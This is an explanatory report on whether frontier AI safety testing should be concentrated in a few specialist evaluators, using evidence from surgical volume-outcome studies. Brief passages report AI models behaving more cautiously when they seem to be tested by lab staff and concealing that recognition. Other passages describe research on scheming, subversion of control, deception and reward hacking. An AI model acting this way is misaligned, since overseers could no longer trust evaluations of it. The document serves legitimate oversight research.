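# Should AI safety evaluation be concentrated in a few high-volume specialist testers?

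## Who tests frontier AI now and what has to be decided

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Their developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. Organizations that the developer does not own or control now do some of this testing too. These organizations are called evaluators, or testers, and a test they run on a model or its developer's safeguards is a third-party evaluation. A regulator who writes rules for this work, a funder who pays for it, or a developer who chooses whom to give access has to decide whether it goes to a few organizations that do it constantly or to many that do it occasionally.

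Developers bring in outside testers for several reasons, some of which favor concentrating the work in a few specialists and some of which favor spreading it out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, gives three. An outsider can confirm the developer's results by rerunning tests or checking the reasoning, study the same question with its own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as microbiology. A few specialists may be enough for a developer who wants the best microbiologist available, but one who wants a fresh method probably gains less by using the same outsider each time.

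### From access to report

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its responses, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the probabilities it gave to each possible next word, or permission to train it further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the weights (the numbers set by training), the training data and the developer's internal documents. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the field and proposes reforms.

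The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed with a better prompt, a tool for running code, or more attempts, so a low score is evidence of safety only if the tester tried hard. Evaluators sometimes ask for a version of the model without its safeguards, because a trained refusal can hide an ability that a determined attacker would recover. Much of an evaluator's skill is in elicitation. Brundage and colleagues say that a short audit with little access will miss abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal.

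The evaluator then has to work out what the scores mean. In "capture the flag" exercises, for example, a contestant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a reviewer should ask whether such exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behavior harder to spot.

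The last stage is the report, which may appear on the evaluator's own site or as a few lines in the developer's system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often leave out the methods and that some do not name the outside evaluator.

An audit is broader than an evaluation because it examines the company as well as its models, checking the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research (METR 2026). METR reviewed the company's argument, whereas an ordinary evaluation would have tested the model.

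Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, a single organization or small team typically works for a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells it. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, the auditor gathers direct evidence over several months, for perhaps $1 million or more. The upper two levels need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. They thought the highest level was infeasible when they wrote. They place METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest level.

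### The evaluators of late 2026

Most specialist evaluators focus on a particular subject. METR measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks without help, and has recently turned to the risks of developers' internal use of AI. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) works on hacking. Transluce studies behavior such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer.

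Governments test models too. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025, CAISI's mandate has centered on national security.

The newest entrants are large consultancies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Brundage and colleagues guess that an audit lasting months costs about $1 million, so spending on this scale could quickly change the number of capable evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture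 for the work, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

Outside organizations currently do a small share of frontier AI testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization behind it. Of the 519 evaluations cited, 68% are internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear across developers, and their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and some evaluators are unnamed, so the actual range of evaluators and funders could be somewhat broader.

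OpenAI has also used some of the same testers repeatedly. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), in response to a survey, that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Sixteen months later it let four outside organizations into its offices, including METR and Apollo. Testing has therefore already become quite concentrated without any regulator choosing that.

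### Working inside the company

Until recently outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release, although OpenAI has shared some earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use, and a test of the finished model can't examine those controls.

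As a remedy, Apollo and several others favor embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access in October 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic has no veto over them, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

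METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later, illustrates what redaction can mean in practice. METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learn what METR concluded but must trust METR about much of the evidence behind it.

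OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of its four assessors has a defined job:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the subject as subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the company's control over it. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
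- METR is to search one training run, OpenAI's largest so far in reinforcement learning (training by reward), for misbehavior that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce has six weeks on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will check how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.
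- Goodfire will analyze the inside of models during training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but came to the same judgment about their access. Under one of the tighter conditions he quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

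METR can thus see what an employee would see at one company and a single training run at another. An evaluator's access depends on its agreement with each developer, and neither reputation nor experience guarantees it. A rule that sent more evaluations to METR would not by itself give it deeper access in each one.

### Volume and concentration

Volume is the number of cases of a given kind that a person or organization handles in a period, usually a year. Concentration is the degree to which a few organizations handle most of the cases. METR keeps a dated list of its model evaluation reports, so its volume is easy to count.

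| Year | Reports | In partnership with a developer | No company involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2026, to November 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

That is fifteen reports in under four years from one of the best-known evaluators. A few cover two models, so the number of models is slightly higher. The UK institute's 30 models in two years average 15 a year. Every AI evaluator is a low-volume provider compared with a busy hospital, which can perform a common operation hundreds of times a year.

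METR remained active in 2026 despite the drop. In February and March it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this assessment. A second round ran from August to October, and METR was also reviewing developers' risk reports. A rule about volume has to specify which of these activities counts as a case, since an organization could have plenty of experience with one and very little with another.

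Simple arithmetic connects volume to concentration. Suppose developers release *R* important models a year, each model goes to *k* outside evaluators, and there are *n* evaluators in all. The average evaluator then handles

*V* = *R* × *k* / *n*

cases a year. Take 30 releases, with one evaluator for each. Three evaluators would do ten cases apiece, and fifteen would do two apiece. If every model went to three evaluators instead of one, the fifteen would each do six. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a field can have many evaluators and still give each one regular practice, provided that several of them test the same model. Somebody has to pay for the repetition, and the developer has to open its doors three times.

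### The case for many and the case for few

Brundage and colleagues call for a large and diverse pool of qualified auditors rather than "a small set of repeat auditors". They argue that a broad pool covers more of the kinds of expertise an audit needs, gives auditors a reason to improve their techniques, and keeps several methods in use at once. They also argue that it reduces the risk that one organization's blind spot or collapse leaves a developer unexamined. They give no target number, and say that how many auditors are enough depends on how many companies need auditing, how deep each audit goes and how many people can do it. They advise policymakers to watch for concentration and to encourage new entrants if it appears.

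Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to share the field with the newcomers, helped write the paper, although it warns that not every author endorses every claim. The paper acknowledges that few people have the technical skill, so it suggests that a lead auditor take responsibility for an audit and subcontract the parts it cannot do itself. A small biosecurity group could then contribute without learning to run an audit. At the highest of its four levels, where the auditor assumes that the company might be trying to deceive it, the paper calls for several teams that work separately.

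The opposite case is harder to attribute to anyone. Its premises come mainly from developers, and the closest thing to a statement of it is the Frontier Model Forum's report, which gives most of the reasons for relying on a small number of evaluators but does not recommend it. The Forum says that few organizations can do assessments that are both rigorous and secure, and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a dangerous subject. It also says that an assessor should show it can handle privileged access responsibly before a developer grants it.

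Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. If he is right, the problem of expertise is even worse, because a complete team would be large and only a handful of organizations could assemble one. The subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues propose is one way around this, but someone would still have to coordinate the specialists and notice what none of them covers.

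The most distinctive argument for having few testers is security. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list seven kinds of risk from outside access, including theft of the model, manipulation of it, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Each additional evaluator gives a thief more people and machines to target. If each evaluator has a chance *p* of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* evaluators is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 6% with three evaluators and 26% with fifteen.

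This argument is much stronger for deep access than for shallow access. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a released model has little that a thief could not get as a customer, whereas one with the weights has the whole model. The formula also leaves out how much harm a leak would do. A leak from an evaluator that works inside every large developer could expose secrets from all of them, and Brundage and colleagues mention that companies sharing an auditor may worry about information passing between them. Hurel and colleagues want common access levels and security controls so that outside evaluation can take place at scale, and they do not conclude that access should stay narrow. These points support limiting how many organizations have the deepest access, but they give little reason to limit how many have shallow access.

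Staff time is the most obvious consideration. Chiodo says that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. These people are the researchers who built the model. Each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems and question the same few employees, often in the weeks before a release. A team that returns regularly could skip much of that introduction.

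Supporters and opponents of concentration agree that capable evaluators are scarce, but they draw different conclusions depending on how they think evaluators become capable. If evaluators improve mainly by doing evaluations, the few dozen important releases each year provide limited practice, and spreading them across many evaluators may leave all of them mediocre. If evaluators improve through hiring and training, or by sharing tools and methods, newcomers can join with little loss of quality, and the field gains the advantages of a broad pool. Neither side bases its argument on data showing whether evaluators who handle more cases find more faults.

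Medicine has such figures for its own work, so it is the natural place to look. Since 1979 researchers have compared hospitals that perform an operation often with those that perform it rarely, and health authorities have used the results to decide where patients may have surgery. Hospitals treat thousands of broadly similar cases and differ widely in how many they handle, and whether a patient survived is hard to dispute. AI evaluators, by contrast, usually don't learn what they missed. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that evaluators search for problems rather than repair them, but some medical specialists also search, such as radiologists who look for tumors in X-rays.

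A regulator, funder or developer can work through the decision in the order medicine had to. The first question is how far results improve with volume after correcting for the difficulty of the cases, because a hospital with easier patients will look better than it is. The next is whether practice causes the improvement, since good hospitals may attract more patients. If practice does cause it, the rule-maker has to know whether the experience belongs to the individual or the organization, and how soon it fades. Testing AI is closer to inspection than to surgery, so the rule-maker also has to know whether practice makes people better at finding faults, and how many more faults a second or third tester would find. Any gain from concentration then has to be weighed against its drawbacks, which include dependence on a few clients, queues, and the damage when a dominant evaluator fails. Comparing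 the rules that health systems have used to concentrate care, and writing one for AI, is worthwhile only after these questions are answered.

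## Measure how results change with volume: what surgery shows

Health researchers use the term "volume-outcome relationship" for the association between how often a provider does a task and how well it turns out. In surgery, they measure it by counting how many times each hospital performs an operation in a year, grouping hospitals with similar counts, and comparing the share of patients who die in each group. *Should operations be regionalized?* (Luft, Bunker and Enthoven, 1979) did this for 12 kinds of operation at 1,498 American hospitals.

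Death rates fell as volume rose for open-heart surgery, coronary bypass, operations on blood vessels and a common prostate operation. Hospitals that did 200 or more of these operations a year had death rates 25% to 41% lower than hospitals that did fewer, after adjusting for the kinds of patients they treated. For hip replacement, the benefit leveled off much earlier, and hospitals doing 50 to 100 a year had death rates almost as low as those doing 200. Death rates for gallbladder removal were unrelated to volume. The figures for bypass or gallbladder removal alone could therefore have misled a health official deciding whether to concentrate all surgery.

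### Reading the death rates

Birkmeyer, Siewers and colleagues (2002) studied the same question in *Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality in the United States*, using data on about 2.5 million patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. Between 1994 and 1999, these patients had one of 14 types of heart, blood vessel or cancer operation. The researchers counted deaths before discharge or within 30 days of surgery. They sorted hospitals into five volume groups, from very low to very high, and adjusted the death rates to estimate what each group's rate would have been if all the groups had treated similar patients.

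Death rates fell with volume for all 14 operations, but by very different amounts. In pancreatic resection, the removal of all or part of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at very-low-volume hospitals and 3.8% at very-high-volume ones, a difference of 125 deaths per 1,000 patients. In carotid endarterectomy, where a surgeon clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent a stroke, the rates were 1.7% and 1.5%, a difference of 2 deaths per 1,000.

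If *L* is the death rate at low-volume hospitals and *H* the rate at high-volume ones, the absolute difference is *L* − *H* and the relative reduction is (*L* − *H*) / *L*. The relative reduction is 77% for pancreatic surgery and 12% for carotid artery surgery. Dividing 1 by the absolute difference gives the number of patients who would have to move from low-volume to high-volume hospitals to prevent one death, assuming that the hospital accounts for the whole difference. This number is 8 for pancreatic surgery and 500 for carotid artery surgery.

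The total benefit also depends on how common the operation is. Birkmeyer and colleagues calculated how many deaths the country would avoid each year if very-low-volume hospitals matched the death rate of the busiest. They estimated 32 for pancreatic resection and 314 for coronary bypass, although the gap in death rates for bypass was less than 2 percentage points. These figures imply that only about 260 patients a year had pancreatic resections at very-low-volume hospitals, while more than 15,000 had bypasses there.

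The most complete recent figures come from Germany, where Nimptsch and Mansky (2017) studied 25 kinds of treatment using discharge records from every acute hospital in the country from 2009 to 2014. They sorted hospitals by volume into five groups with roughly equal numbers of patients. The table shows median volumes and adjusted death rates for the lowest and highest groups in seven operations.

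| Operation | Cases a year, lowest and highest group | Deaths per 1,000 patients, lowest and highest group | Absolute difference per 1,000 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic resection for cancer | 3 and 57 | 117 and 64 | 53 | 45% |
| Complex esophageal surgery for cancer | 2 and 54 | 105 and 58 | 47 | 45% |
| Open repair of an aortic aneurysm | 3 and 39 | 78 and 47 | 31 | 40% |
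| Partial lung removal for cancer | 5 and 272 | 38 and 20 | 18 | 47% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 16 and 165 | 9.7 and 7.5 | 2.2 | 23% |
| Aneurysm repair from inside the artery | 6 and 64 | 17 and 16 | 1 | 6% (not statistically significant) |
| Hip replacement | 49 and 619 | 2.3 and 1.0 | 1.3 | 57% |

Hip replacement has the largest relative reduction in deaths in the table and almost the smallest absolute one. Busy hospitals cut deaths by more than half, but this saves only about one patient in 800, so advocates and opponents of concentration could each cite an accurate figure. The absolute figure is usually more useful to a rule-maker, who has to weigh the deaths prevented against longer journeys and closed departments.

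The labels "low volume" and "high volume" need as much care as the percentages, because their meaning varies between operations and even between studies of the same disease. A German hospital in the lowest-volume group for hip replacement typically did 49 replacements a year, nearly as many operations as a hospital in the highest-volume group for pancreatic surgery. *Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery* (Ho, Rama and colleagues, 2026) describes a review whose studies put low-volume hospitals anywhere from 10 to 61 operations a year and high-volume ones anywhere from 19 to 201, so a hospital doing 40 could belong to either group.

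For anyone setting a minimum volume, the point where results stop improving much is more useful than the difference in results between the highest and lowest volumes. In *Hospital volume-mortality association after esophagectomy for cancer*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies with 385,469 patients who had surgery to remove the esophagus. The odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) were 53% lower in the highest volume groups than in the lowest. The risk fell quickly as volume rose to about 45 of these operations a year per hospital, and changed little after that.

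Death rates do not always fall steadily as volume rises. *Hospital volume and outcomes of surgical repair* is a national study of emergency repairs to a torn aorta. It found that 29.3% of patients died at hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume, compared with 19.6% in the highest quarter. The lowest death rate, 16.3%, was in the second-highest quarter.

### How many studies find an effect

Most studies find better results at busier hospitals. *Interpreting the Volume–Outcome Relationship in the Context of Health Care Quality*, the Institute of Medicine's summary of a 2000 workshop, reports this pattern in three-quarters of the studies reviewed. *Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery* (Levaillant, Marcilly and colleagues, 2021) reports it in 86.2% of studies across twelve surgical specialties. When Nimptsch and Mansky compared volume groups in the German data, busier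 hospitals had lower death rates for 20 of the 25 treatments. They found the same pattern for 17 treatments when they treated volume as continuous and tested for a steady trend.

These shares make the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, and Di and colleagues saw signs of this in their own material. One of their two tests for this bias was positive, and when they corrected for it by adding 18 hypothetical missing studies, the estimated reduction in the odds of death fell from 53% to 44%. Many studies also draw on the same records. Auerbach notes in *Localizing Care to High-Volume Centers* that 63% of the studies in one large review came from New York State. Researchers have also favored rare operations. Halm, Lee and Chassin (2000) found in *Volume and Outcome in Cancer Surgery* that there were more publications on pancreas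 and esophagus operations than on breast, bowel and lung operations combined, although far more people have the latter.

*Association of hospital and surgeon volume with mortality following major surgical procedures* (Hoshijima, Wajima and colleagues, 2019) pooled existing meta-analyses and found that higher hospital volume was associated with significantly lower mortality in 15 of 19 operations. None of the 19 met the review's standard for "convincing" evidence on hospital volume, and the reviewers rated the evidence quality as very low for 17 and low for the other two. The range in which they estimated the effect in a new setting would probably fall excluded "no effect" for only three operations: removal of the head of the pancreas, and repair of aortic aneurysms before and after they burst. For most operations, then, a health system that has not checked its own figures can't be sure that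 its busier hospitals are safer.

Some good studies find no benefit from higher volume. A Dutch audit of 43,538 patients at 68 hospitals, *Is hospital volume related to quality of hip fracture care?*, found no relation between volume and deaths in the hospital or within 30 days. In the German data, pneumonia patients were slightly more likely to die at the busiest hospitals (115 deaths per 1,000 patients) than at the least busy (108 per 1,000).

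One American study found no association between volume and death for any of four operations that usually show a strong effect, according to 2 Minute Medicine. *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure of surgical quality* covers 261,412 patients who had pancreatic, esophageal, aortic aneurysm or bypass surgery in 2008. Its statistical model allows for the fact that patients at the same hospital share its strengths and weaknesses, whereas simpler models treat each patient as independent evidence and so find significant results too easily. The choice of model probably isn't the whole explanation, because Nimptsch and Mansky also allowed for shared hospitals and still found clear effects for pancreatic surgery, esophageal surgery and open aneurysm repair. They had six years of complete national records, while the American researchers had a one-year sample.

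Whether an effect appears can also depend on the outcome measured. Thompson, Rapson and colleagues (2007), in *Hospital volume does not influence long-term survival of patients undergoing surgery*, studied Scottish patients with cancer of the stomach or esophagus. Of 3,293 patients diagnosed between 1997 and 1999, 1,302 had surgery, and the researchers tracked them for five years. Those who had surgery at busier hospitals did not survive longer.

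*The influence of specialisation on the management and outcome*, an English study of the same two cancers, did find an effect. For each additional ten patients a doctor operated on per year, the odds of dying within 30 days of esophageal surgery were 40% lower, though the margin of error only narrowly excluded no effect. The two results are compatible, because a skilled team can make the first month safer, but survival over five years depends mostly on the cancer itself. In Scotland, fewer than one in five of all the patients were still alive after five years. The English study also counted cases per doctor, while the Scottish one counted them per hospital.

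Carotid surgery has the opposite problem, since its figures may hide an effect of volume. The main danger of the operation is a stroke, which is also what it is meant to prevent. Auerbach points out that billing records often can't show whether a stroke came before the operation or because of it, so most researchers counted deaths, which are much rarer. The curve for carotid surgery may therefore be flat partly because researchers counted deaths instead of strokes.

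The studies provide strong evidence that busy hospitals have fewer deaths in a few dangerous operations, and weaker evidence of a small difference in many common ones. For bowel cancer surgery, one of the common operations, the evidence emerged slowly. Three of the four studies of hospital volume that Halm and colleagues reviewed in 2000 found no significant relation. In 2026, Ho and colleagues drew on ten systematic reviews and found that the odds of death were 23% to 27% lower at high-volume hospitals, with no consistent difference in complications such as leaks from the rejoined bowel.

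### Which operations have steep curves

Outcomes improve most with volume in operations that are rare, complicated and dangerous. Halm and colleagues found the largest differences in surgery on the pancreas and esophagus, where seven to fifteen patients would have to move to a high-volume provider to prevent one death. For bowel cancer surgery, 50 to 100 patients would have to move. In Germany, Nimptsch and Mansky found that volume had an effect in all six operations in their group of major abdominal and chest surgery, but in only three of the five low-risk operations.

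Difficulty also matters within a single specialty. *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes* covers two decades of operations on Korean patients born with heart defects. In the lowest-risk category, 2.6% of patients died at hospitals that did 17 or fewer operations a year, compared with 0.2% at busier ones. In the highest-risk category, 23.2% died at the low-volume hospitals and 4.6% at the busier ones. The absolute gap was about 24 deaths per 1,000 patients in the lowest-risk category and 186 in the highest, though the relative gap was larger for the low-risk cases.

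The two ways of repairing an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, make a useful comparison because they treat the same disease. In open repair, the surgeon cuts into the abdomen, and the busiest hospitals in the German data had 31 fewer deaths per 1,000. In the newer method, the surgeon threads a lining up through a blood vessel, and the difference nearly disappears. The newer method is less dangerous, which leaves less room for a busy hospital to do better. Doctors also choose between the methods partly by the patient's condition, so the two groups of patients may differ in ways that affect the death rates.

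Much of the advantage of busy hospitals seems to come after the operation. When a patient has a complication and then dies of it, researchers call the death a "failure to rescue." *Effect of hospital volume on gastric cancer resection outcome in Switzerland* analyzed national records of stomach cancer surgery. The busiest hospitals reported a higher proportion of severe complications but fewer failures to rescue, and their death rate was 2.2%, compared with 4.6% at the least busy hospitals.

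*Current Trends in Volume and Surgical Outcomes in Gastric Cancer* (Marano, Verre and colleagues, 2023) describes Japanese figures for total removal of the stomach that fit this account. Leaks where the surgeon had rejoined the gut were about as common at low-volume hospitals as at high-volume ones. Septic shock, which can follow from a leak, was more common at low-volume hospitals, and 3.1% of their patients died, compared with 1.2% at high-volume hospitals. For partial removal, however, the low-volume hospitals also had more leaks, so better rescue can't be the whole explanation.

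Flat curves are found mostly in common operations with a settled method and few deaths. Gallbladder removal showed no relation between volume and results in the United States in 1979, or in Germany 35 years later. Curves can also change over time. The prostate operation that had a clear volume effect in 1979 had none in the German data.

Esophageal surgery has become much safer as well. *Optimal Hospital Volume to Minimize Postoperative Mortality After Esophagectomy for Cancer* cites a 2024 audit which found that 1.4% of patients in England and Wales died within 30 days. This may be partly because Britain has already concentrated the surgery, but a health system with a death rate that low can no longer save 120 patients in every 1,000 by concentrating it further.

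### Which AI evaluations resemble them

Nobody has plotted results against volume for AI evaluators, so we can only infer which kinds of evaluation resemble which kinds of operation. The surgical pattern suggests asking how standard the procedure is, how often it goes wrong, and how much then depends on the team's response.

Running a standardized benchmark is probably closest to gallbladder removal. The questions are fixed, a program scores the answers, and a tester with the code and a working setup should get about the same score the second time as the twentieth. Volume would matter little, so a regulator could let many organizations run these benchmarks.

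Tests of what an AI agent can do with tools, such as breaking into a practice network, may be more like hip replacement as it looked in 1979. A new team is likely to make mistakes at first, such as giving the model a broken tool or too few attempts, but it could learn to avoid most of them within a modest number of evaluations. When a model is so new that nobody yet knows how to get the best from it, elicitation is harder and results probably improve more steeply with volume.

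Open-ended investigation looks most like pancreatic surgery. Examples include METR's search of an OpenAI training run for misbehavior and Apollo Research's study of whether training encourages subversion. Such projects are rare and have no settled method, and much depends on how the team handles surprises. An odd passage in a model's reasoning could be the result of a bug in the test, a sign that the model has recognized the test, or real misbehavior. Telling these apart in time to change the investigation is the closest equivalent evaluators have to rescuing a patient after a surgical complication. The comparison may exaggerate the value of practice, because pancreatic operations resemble each other far more than investigations of frontier models do.

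The surgical thresholds do not apply directly to AI evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates about 15 models a year, which would be a low volume for a hospital removing esophagi, but a single evaluation can take weeks and include thousands of attempts by the model. Surgical researchers have also struggled to decide what to count as a case. Halm and colleagues complained that no study of pancreatic surgery had properly addressed the question of "volume of what". Nimptsch and Mansky tested whether this choice matters by counting all similar procedures toward a hospital's volume, instead of only the one whose deaths they were measuring. The results stayed much the same for 23 of the 25 treatments. If AI evaluation behaves similarly, a regulator could count related kinds of testing together without losing much.

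The small number of evaluations also limits what concentration can achieve. The 75 public system cards mentioned earlier cite about 166 outside evaluations. If moving all these evaluations to high-volume testers reduced missed faults by 2 per 1,000, the difference in carotid surgery, the expected reduction would be a third of one missed fault. With a difference of 125 per 1,000, as in American pancreatic surgery, it would be about 21. Missing even one fault could be disastrous if it concerned biological weapons, but the larger reduction is plausible only for the kinds of evaluation where results improve sharply with volume.

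## Correct for the difficulty of the cases

Surgical researchers usually adjust a hospital's death rate for its case mix, meaning the kinds of cases it handles and how difficult they are. AI testers have a case mix too, and ignoring it can make the weaker of two testers look better.

Suppose a specialist and an occasional tester each examine 100 models, and every model has one serious fault that eventually becomes known. The specialist gets mostly hard cases, and the occasional tester gets mostly easy ones.

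| | Faults found in hard cases | Faults found in easy cases | Faults found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 48 of 80 (60%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |
| Occasional tester | 10 of 20 (50%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The specialist does better than the occasional tester on both hard and easy cases, yet its overall rate is 15 percentage points lower. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because hard cases make up four-fifths of the specialist's work and only one-fifth of the occasional tester's. A regulator who saw only the last column would send more work to the weaker tester.

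### Harder patients or healthier ones

*The effect of hospital volume on patient outcomes in severe acute pancreatitis* (Shen, Lu and Li, 2012) found a similar pattern among 22,551 people in Taiwan with a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. At hospitals that saw one patient a year with the condition, 12.8% died, compared with 16.6% at hospitals that saw 14 or more. But patients were sicker at the busiest hospitals, where 60% had organ failure, compared with 48% at the quietest. After adjustment for differences in the patients and the type of hospital, the odds of death were 42% lower at the busiest hospitals.

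In American pancreatic surgery, patients at busy hospitals tend to be slightly healthier and so easier to treat. *Race, Insurance, and Sex-Based Disparities in Access to High-Volume Centers for Pancreatectomy* (Williamson, Ebrahimian and colleagues, 2023) covers planned operations between 2005 and 2018. Patients at hospitals that did more than 20 of these a year had slightly fewer other illnesses. For example, 3.9% had heart failure, compared with 5.3% elsewhere. They were also more likely to live in the richest quarter of neighborhoods. A likely reason is that people with time to choose a hospital and money to travel tend to pick a busy one, and these people are healthier on average.

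Both tendencies can appear in the same group. *Patterns of Referral for Common Cancer Surgery in the United States* compares patients who had surgery where they were diagnosed with those who went elsewhere for it. Of those who went elsewhere, 37.6% had cancer beyond the earliest stage, compared with 30.3% of the others, which made the group that went elsewhere harder to treat. But that group was more likely to have private insurance.

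Adjusting for severity with a crude measure can still leave the direction of the bias in doubt. A Japanese study of severe burns concluded that patients were more likely to die at hospitals that treated many such patients. Osuka, Miyao and Kuroki (2020) objected in *Comment on “volume-outcome relationship on survival and cost benefits in severe burn injury”* that the study's handling of transfers between hospitals and its measure of burn severity could have biased the result.

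Specialist AI evaluators could have harder or easier cases than other testers. A developer may ask METR to test its most capable model and leave a minor update to someone else, which would make METR's cases harder. If METR also gets deeper access and more time, faults become easier to find. A regulator can't tell which effect is stronger without recording both how capable each model is and how much access and time the tester had.

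### How risk adjustment works

Risk adjustment compares a provider's results with those expected of an average provider with the same cases. In *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality*, Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2010) applied the standard method to American Medicare records. They fitted a statistical model to all the patients to estimate each person's chance of dying from their age, sex, race, other illnesses, the urgency of the operation and the typical income in their area. The sum of these chances across a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths. If the ratio of observed to expected deaths is above 1, the hospital did worse than average with patients like its own. Multiplying this ratio by the average death rate gives the hospital's adjusted death rate.

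The same steps rank the two evaluators correctly. Together they missed 42% of the faults in hard cases and 9% of those in easy cases. At those rates, the specialist would have missed 35.4 faults. It actually missed 33, so its ratio of actual to expected misses is 0.93. The occasional tester would have missed 15.6 and missed 18, a ratio of 1.15.

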